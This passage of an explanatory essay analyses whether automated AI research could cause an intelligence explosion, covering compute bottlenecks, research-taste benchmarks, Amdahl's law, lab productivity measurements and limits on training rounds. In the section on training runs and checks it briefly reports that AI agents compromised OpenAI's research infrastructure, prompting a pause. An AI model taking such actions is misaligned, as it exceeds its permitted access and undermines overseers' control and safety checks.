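If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute held at 1, only the compute term is left, and the speed approaches

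(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.83 the exponent is 5, so unlimited labour makes research at most 32 times as fast.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | 320,000 | no ceiling |

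The imagined laboratory has 1,000 times as much labour as before. Depending on σ, its research goes between 2 and 330 times as fast.

The ceiling depends almost as much on the weights as on σ. If a laboratory spends its money well, an input's weight equals its share of the research budget at the start. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes between 59 and 75 per cent. Raising the weight on compute from one half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at σ = 0.71. Many published ceilings assume equal weights, so they are too high if this guess is right. The ceiling also rises in proportion to compute, so tripling a laboratory's chips would triple its maximum speed.

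A ceiling on speed is enough to stop an explosion if ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation with no duplicated effort and β = 0.5, each fourfold improvement in software halves its growth rate for a given research effort. At σ = 0.71, even infinitely many researchers can raise research effort only 5.7-fold. By the time software is 32 times as good (5.7²), its growth rate has fallen back to where it started, and it keeps falling.

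Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the general conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. In the notation of Jones's equation, where r is the returns to research effort, they are:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r is above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight is above 1 |
| σ below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

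They consider the last condition fairly implausible because, if it held, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

In the middle case, if labour's weight is only one-third, r has to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill point out that correcting for this, by dividing r by three, brings all their own estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller allowance for fixed compute, which lowered their r from 4 to 3. Dividing by three instead would have made their final value about 0.5 rather than 1.2.

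### What four laboratories' budgets imply

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. In that case

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, a laboratory uses 10^σ times as much of it per employee. At σ = 0.5 that is about three times as much, so spending on compute shrinks relative to wages. At σ = 2 it is a hundred times as much, and compute takes over the budget.

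Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from 27 observations, one per laboratory per year. On this estimate, researchers can easily substitute for compute, and fixed hardware would not prevent an explosion.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. Whitfill and Wu divided a laboratory's research compute by the compute in its training runs, which gives the number of experiments near full size that it can run. These experiments have become more expensive, because the compute used in training runs has grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. At the recent rate of growth in training costs, an experiment that uses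 1 per cent of the largest run's compute becomes 3.5 times as expensive each year. Yet laboratories have spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments, which suggests that they need them. In this version σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

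The two estimates differ because the same spending looks like a response to falling prices if the input is compute, but to rising prices if it is full-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | σ with compute | σ with near-full-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
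| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The adjustment in the last row allows for the possibility that a boom in AI research raised both pay and compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but one of the estimates for compute, 0.89, is about one standard error below the threshold of 1. The ceiling at 0.89 would be around 300-fold, so this result casts doubt only on the late stages of an explosion.

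Statistically, the second version has an advantage. Whitfill and Wu observe that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate. But the second version depends more on their weakest data. They had one report of OpenAI's spending in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-sized experiments, so the data can't show whether laboratories ran fewer of them as their cost rose. The ratio is also doubtful. If only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final runs, experiments could have used as much as nine times the compute of those runs, not a third.

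They also had to guess many wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. They treat all labour as equally skilled.

Critics also found that the estimates of training compute cover only published models. By this method, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 together would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. If every figure were off by the same factor, σ would not change, but an error that grew as computing got cheaper would change it.

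Another critic doubted that laboratories choose the cheapest mix. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If so, the cheapest mix would put about two and a half times as much money into researchers as into research compute. But OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024, less than it spent on research compute. Companies growing this fast may be unable to hire and train good people quickly enough, in which case their budgets are weak evidence about σ.

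*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. The findings are still useful for explaining the disagreement. The value of σ depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

### Epoch AI's objection and Davidson's replies

Researchers at Epoch AI had argued for a strong bottleneck without data on AI. They conceded that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, but noted that inputs elsewhere in the economy often replace each other poorly. A 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI's researchers wrote that the same value in AI research would end a software-only explosion after "less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". They would be right if β is about 1, because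 progress would then return to its original pace once software was 5.7 times as efficient.

Tom Davidson replied in what he called a rough research note, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first disputed the use of estimates from other industries, which by his account put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87 and so imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. Most of these estimates measure what happens within a year or so, before companies have reorganised production around the more plentiful input. Over longer periods σ seems to be closer to 1, and AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The studies also cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten.

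Factory data also don't show what happens when workers become more intelligent. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. At σ = 0.71 with equal weights, even an infinite number of researchers could not speed up progress that much. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that AI researchers don't think the ceiling is that low.

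The history of AI gives a better test. By one rough estimate, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, and research labour by three or four. If the two had equal weights at the start and σ were 0.71, compute would now be so plentiful that it would warrant only about 1 to 2.5 per cent of the research budget. Laboratories spend more than half on it. This is strong evidence against a low σ between labour and raw compute, but only weak evidence about σ between labour and near-full-sized experiments, which did not become plentiful because training runs grew as well.

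Davidson's second reply is that the world's capacity to run those experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If the experiments were essential, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. However, the progress came from a few laboratories, whose own capacity may not have fallen. For example, a company that raises the cost of its largest run from $1 million to $100 million can also spend $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the $100 million run.

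Davidson suggests that researchers could run ever smaller experiments and extrapolate from the results. Most of the evidence is against this. A small test would have undervalued the Transformer. Josephson (2025) also reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. Laboratories limited to small experiments would therefore probably miss some of the most valuable ideas, though not the many refinements that help about equally at every scale.

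His third reply is that the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. The ceiling rises as software improves, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1.

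This is the best of the three replies, but it depends on two conditions. First, the efficiency of running finished models and the efficiency of training new ones must improve together, because if σ is below 1, the slower improvement limits overall progress. Second, laboratories must stop raising their target capability. If they use each gain in efficiency to train a more capable model, a near-full-sized experiment still takes the same fraction of their chips, so they can't run more of them. A laboratory could avoid this by keeping its target capability fixed and reaching it with less and less compute. It would then first get AI researchers that are more numerous and need less compute to run. It would get more intelligent ones only when it used the saved compute for a larger effective training run.

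The argument about efficiency also explains why a single value of σ can't settle the debate. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the production function describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion is a feedback loop over time. A laboratory that gains little from extra researchers today could still accelerate if their discoveries let it run next month's experiments with less compute.

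Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and argues that the exact value makes little difference until labour has grown by several factors of ten. But the difference is already threefold at a thousand times the labour, where the speed is 10 at σ = 0.83 and 32 at σ = 1. At a hundred thousand times, it is about sixteenfold. He puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10 to 40 per cent, where an explosion means that better software raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. That is much higher than one would expect from the manufacturing figures.

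### How efficiently AI chooses experiments

Davidson's remaining argument is that very capable researchers would get more out of each experiment, because they would choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from the results. In the production function, needing half as much compute to reach the same result has the same effect as doubling K, which doubles the ceiling.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call this skill experimental research taste. To measure it in *TasteVal*, they wrote eight AI research problems on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. In a published example that they left out of the test, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts clean text as well as possible.

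The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets results. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing, so that programming skill doesn't affect the score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. The model is compared with the best human attempt on each problem. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

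The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

If σ is 0.71 and the weights are equal, a multiplier of 2.3 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 13. Four more doublings of the multiplier, a year's progress at the recent rate, would raise the ceiling to about 210. But the multiplier can't double indefinitely, because even a researcher who picks the best experiment at once has to run it. If that run takes 4 of the 40 hours, choosing perfectly reduces the time at most tenfold, unless the researcher finds a shorter run that reaches the same score.

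The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn scored each model's final result on a scale where a weak starting solution is 0 and the expert's solution is 1. This score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Models have therefore become much faster at matching an expert's results, but their ability to surpass those results has improved far less. An explosion also needs the ability to surpass experts, because the research has to keep producing improvements that people have not found.

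Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Some combined known methods and a few modified a known method, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs also found none. The human experts invented nothing either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to show originality.

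Jaffe and Sherburn ran two further tests that bear on the bottleneck. In the first, they made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which adds labour while compute stays fixed. Its compute multiplier rose 1.38-fold while its total cost rose by 53 per cent. σ describes this kind of substitution, but the interval for the increase, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no gain. In the second, they asked models to predict an experiment's score before anyone ran it. A researcher who could always do this would hardly need experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend models would close 90 per cent of it around October 2030.

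The problems in TasteVal are easier than a laboratory's in ways that probably favour AI. Each comes with a quick and reliable score, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which problem is worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Every experiment also fits on one chip, so the test can't show whether AI can choose small experiments that predict the results of very large ones. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this point. On the other hand, Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to improve the models' performance, and giving them the same budget as the experts would probably have raised it.

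Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their trend to two existing models of AI progress, though they stress that the results are naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Model, the chance that improving taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last rises from 51 to 88 per cent. The second model, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In this model, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15 per cent, but even a generous estimate for the past two years is only 9 per cent. On Jaffe and Sherburn's trend, each point also makes experiment compute go about 16 per cent further. Progress would then sustain itself for most plausible values of the other inputs, but only if AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending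 still goes to people, progress sustains itself in fewer cases, and in none where experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

### The experiment to run inside a laboratory

A laboratory could measure σ directly by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Random assignment removes the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which wages, prices and model sizes all changed together. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising researchers' compute budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes varying both labour and compute, and suggests using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for human staff. It also mentions the still cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

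The managers' answers could help to set the weights, but they would be almost no use for estimating σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.38 times if it is 0.71 and 1.41 times if it is 1, and no manager can judge differences that small. A tenfold increase in labour makes progress 1.8, 2.4 and 3.2 times as fast, which is still hard to tell apart in noisy research. A hundredfold increase makes it 2, 3.9 and 10 times as fast. The test therefore needs very large differences in labour, which several companies could now arrange with AI agents, though none could with human researchers.

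Some teams would get one agent, others ten and others a hundred, all with the same amount of compute for experiments. A second group of teams would have the same number of agents but different amounts of compute, because the weights also have to be estimated from the data. The test would need to run for several months, since Davidson's argument about reorganising research implies that a short test would underestimate σ.

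The laboratory would then have to try each team's best improvements in a training run near full size and measure how much compute they save. If the ideas from teams with many agents and few chips work as well in the large run as in their own small tests, extra researchers can replace compute, as in Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. If those teams' gains disappear in the large run while those of teams with more chips remain, the second estimate is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill warn that few organisations have enough compute for tests at that scale. Those that do, the leading AI companies, already run such comparisons before each major model but seldom publish them.

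## Find the tasks and waiting times that faster machines leave in place

Even with enough chips for every experiment, tasks that only people can do would still cause delays, and so would steps that take months no matter how fast anyone thinks. Yudkowsky's series leaves out both kinds of delay.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. If a fraction p of a job's original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

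speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If machines do 80 days' worth of a 100-day research project 100 times faster, those 80 days shrink to 0.8 and the other 20 remain. The project then takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster than before.

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
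| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once machines are fast enough, the share of the work they can do matters more than their speed. If they do 80 per cent of the work, going from 100 times faster to infinitely fast adds almost nothing. Having them do 95 per cent instead more than triples the project's speed.

The economist William Baumol described the same effect in the 1960s, observing that a string quartet takes as many hours to play as it ever did. As factories became more productive, activities like that took up a growing share of total costs. In the 100-day project, human work rises from 20 per cent of the time to 96 per cent once the machines are faster. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017 and concluded that growth may depend on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

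Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Economists usually allow some substitution. A team short of human judgement might, for instance, try more ideas and choose among them less carefully. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which may differ from the one between researchers and compute, the formula becomes

speedup = ((1 − p) + p·s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

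At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, the project in the example becomes 12.8 times faster instead of 4.8, and its maximum speedup is 25 times instead of 5.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the novel part of a task as the part that AI can't speed up. It discusses both Amdahl's law and John Gustafson's 1988 counterargument that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A laboratory could likewise run a hundred experiments for each human decision where it used to run one. It would learn more from each decision, though probably not a hundred times more.

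The human share of research tasks can also keep shrinking. In Tadepalli's model some tasks always remain for people, but the ceiling on the speed-up isn't fixed. Suppose, as before, that a tenfold increase in the time horizon leaves people with 32 per cent of the tasks they had. Under Amdahl's law the ceiling then rises 3.2-fold, and at the pace METR measured in November 2026 this would happen every year. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others in which automation that advances fast enough in both software and hardware produces an explosion despite the remaining human tasks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

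### How much of the research machines do

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. Agents were doing more of every kind of research work than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. People also had to steer the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

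OpenAI's November success rates, such as 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents. Researchers may also have chosen different tasks as the models improved, so a rising success rate could partly reflect that change rather than better agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Agents therefore succeed less often at building the systems that experiments run on than at describing the results.

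Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In September the company published a broader measure, which *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes as the extent to which AI is building the next version of itself. The share of research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Claude took some part in more than 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). It did not yet work fully autonomously on any of the tasks that Anthropic examined, according to the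 Israeli newspaper Globes.

The main task left to people is choosing what to do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the performance that weak supervision loses, in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

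Anthropic also tested models' judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had chosen badly, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another model, which knew how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

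Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic see the division of labour between people and AI in much the same way. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialists credit people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, although some who work on pre-training developed ideas jointly with an agent. Anthropic argues that great ideas matter less than this suggests. Ideas like the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, choosing directions might be only 5 per cent of the work, which by Amdahl's law would still allow a speedup of up to 20-fold.

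### From shares to speed

The p in Amdahl's law is a share of the time a project originally took, and none of the companies' figures measures that share. Agents can write most of the code, or work more hours than people, while the step that delays a project takes as long as before.

If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else went on as before, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, if people rarely had to wait for the parts that Claude now does.

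The eightfold increase in code is even harder to interpret, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then at most double the amount of research, and therefore of code. An eightfold rise means that one of these assumptions is wrong. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa offers several explanations. AI may write longer code to do the same job, or researchers may use AI for jobs they would previously have skipped, where the code is worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as usual. Other researchers at METR disagree with parts of his analysis.

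Faster coding has also created more work elsewhere. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck, so the company introduced an automated reviewer. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Because it would have missed the other two-thirds, it can reduce the human work but not replace it.

Asking researchers what AI is worth to them avoids some of these problems. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was up to 40 per cent of their team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its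 compute. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without, the agents make each person 1.7 times as productive. By then, OpenAI's agents were working a total of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, so an agent's workday would be worth about an eighth of a person's.

A gain in researchers' productivity doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for progress to double. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that labour would have to speed up about fivefold. Anthropic had written that doubling progress would require an uplift about ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research takes this to mean roughly 40-fold and finds that hard to believe. For each guess, the table assumes that progress rises as a fixed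 power of productivity, with the exponent chosen to match the guess.

| Source of the guess | Productivity needed to double progress | Progress if productivity is 1.7× | Progress if productivity is 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5× | 1.3× | 2.2× |
| Redwood Research | 5× | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | 40× | 1.1× | 1.3× |

Measuring the speed of progress itself is better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with access to the company's internal data. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports these figures and adds that METR observed no bottleneck that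 would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding.

OpenAI reports a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* says that the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is 17 per cent faster, though the two estimates cover different periods and models. OpenAI's agents work several times as many hours as its researchers, but the company has not obviously become several times faster at improving its models.

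### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

Even if AI takes over all the research, each new system must be built before it can help build the next. Ord worked out the implications of the time each round takes, called the generation time.

1. Suppose every round takes a year. Only ten rounds finish in ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so capability after ten years is finite. This is true however large the gains are, and even if each gain is exponentially larger than the one before.

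2. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum, such as a day. Any stretch of time then contains only a limited number of rounds.

3. Reaching infinity by a fixed date therefore takes infinitely many rounds before that date. The generation times have to add up to a finite total, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many ever shorter stages. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year and so on meet it, because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year don't, even though they also shrink towards zero, because their total grows without limit.

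4. Capability also has to pass every level eventually, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition. The gains may shrink, but not too quickly. Gains that halve every time, as in the counterexample to Good's argument, fail this condition.

Growth is singular if and only if both conditions hold. Exceeding one by a wide margin doesn't make up for missing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2^A, capability rises extremely fast but never becomes infinite. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds 1/n to capability, capability becomes infinite after about 101 years, but the first million rounds together add only about 14 times as much as the first round alone. We can therefore infer little about how soon growth becomes dramatic from whether it is singular.

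The equations that reach infinity in under five years at r = 1.5 assume a continuous loop, in which each small improvement immediately helps with the next. If each round takes some minimum time, returns above 1 can still produce super-exponential growth, but the date at which growth becomes infinite is an artefact of the equations. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal outcome, although it looked like a rare special case in the continuous models.

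Forecasters can miss this if they track the doubling time instead of the generation time. Suppose each round takes a year, and capability grows 2-fold in the first, 4-fold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5, and keeps halving each year. These doubling times look like Yudkowsky's series, but only one round finishes each year, so capability stays finite.

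Measuring growth for a while can't establish whether a singularity will occur either. Suppose capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date, though a forecaster might infer a singularity from the first three months. Both of Ord's conditions concern infinitely many rounds, so a few rounds can provide only suggestive evidence.

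The choice of units matters less here than it did for measuring capability. If a quantity goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does too. Two analysts can therefore disagree about whether AI improves linearly or exponentially and still agree about a singularity. A time horizon is an exception, since it could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on the kind of task in the test, without becoming able to do harder tasks.

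### The series with a floor of three months

Suppose that no doubling in Yudkowsky's series can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take two years, one year, six months and three months, so after 3.75 years speed is 16 times what it was at the start. Every later doubling takes three months.

| Years from the start | No floor | Floor of 3 months | Floor of 1 year | Always 2 years |
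|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4× | 4× | 4× | 2.8× |
| 4 | infinite | 32× | 8× | 4× |
| 5 | – | 512× | 16× | 5.7× |
| 6 | – | 8,192× | 32× | 8× |
| 10 | – | 537 million× | 512× | 32× |

Growth settles at a doubling every quarter, or 16-fold a year, which is as much improvement as Moore's law brings in eight years. Even with a floor of one year, doublings come twice as often as under Moore's law.

The minimum time per round limits how many rounds fit into a year, but it doesn't limit how much each round improves capability. With four rounds a year, capability grows 2.1-fold annually if each round improves it by 20 per cent, and 256-fold if each round quadruples it. If each round adds only a fixed amount, capability grows linearly. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the shortest possible round and the gain it brings.

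Ord thinks it plausible that each round multiplies capability by a roughly constant factor. In the explosion he then describes, human research would at first drive ordinary exponential growth. As AI took over, rounds would become shorter and growth would be super-exponential. Once rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than before, and it would finally level off as the systems approached some limit. He also warns that the absence of a singularity shouldn't reassure us, since running today's progress at ten times the speed would fit a decade of it into each year.

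### Training runs, checks and ways round them

The actual floor depends on which part of AI development the loop improves. In Ord's examples, replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving pre-training takes months, and rewriting a "scaffold", the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, takes seconds. The shortest loops don't determine the overall pace for long, because a model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably run out of improvements soon unless something else also changes.

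For a better model trained from scratch, the largest delay is the training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because each training step starts from the result of the last. A developer can also stop earlier, but on the same chips, a one-week run uses a thirteenth of the compute of a 13-week run. Software progress would make up the difference in 13 months if training efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, or in 28 months if it rises threefold a year.

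Efficiency gains can shorten each round if the developer aims for the same capability every time. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a model that takes 90 days to train now would take 9 days next year and less than a day the year after. But if each round has to produce a better model, the developer can't use the whole gain to shorten training. Eth and Davidson considered systems that keep speeding up their successors' training, and Ord expects that process to reach some minimum training time too.

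Chan and colleagues suggest another way to avoid waiting for long training runs: keep improving one model after its main training. A 2023 survey they cite, by Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, found that many such improvements, including fine-tuning and the use of tools, raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. One per cent of a 90-day run is less than a day on the same chips, so this kind of loop could repeat many times between full training runs. Nobody knows how many rounds a model can take before its developer needs to train a new one, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much training time would hold back an explosion.

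Someone also has to check each new system before it joins the research. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A two-week check adds about 15 per cent to a three-month round, but it triples a one-week round. As the other steps get faster, checks take up more of each round, as the human tasks did under Amdahl's law. A company in a hurry would then have more reason to shorten the checks.

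Stopping one kind of work doesn't necessarily stop the rest. In August OpenAI placed further security restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Public release doesn't delay the loop, because a company can use a new model in its own research before selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

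### Many researchers at once

A laboratory could try to make up for slow rounds by doing more in each one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models in one study produced in up to eight hours of AI research work. The estimate assumes that models as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models.

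Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort through the exponent λ, but it sets no limit on the speed of progress. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast. A year of progress would then take little more than two hours, which is less time than many single experiments take. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested these equations only against growth rates of a few per cent a year.

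The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI, adds the missing limit. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have discovered only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the problem into different useful parts and put the results together again. Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. It includes simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software that coordinates teams of agents. In his model,

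effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelization technology can absorb)

The outcome of full automation then depends on how quickly that technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth of research inputs, the usual models are right. If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than the inputs, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't keep raising it. In this model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one.

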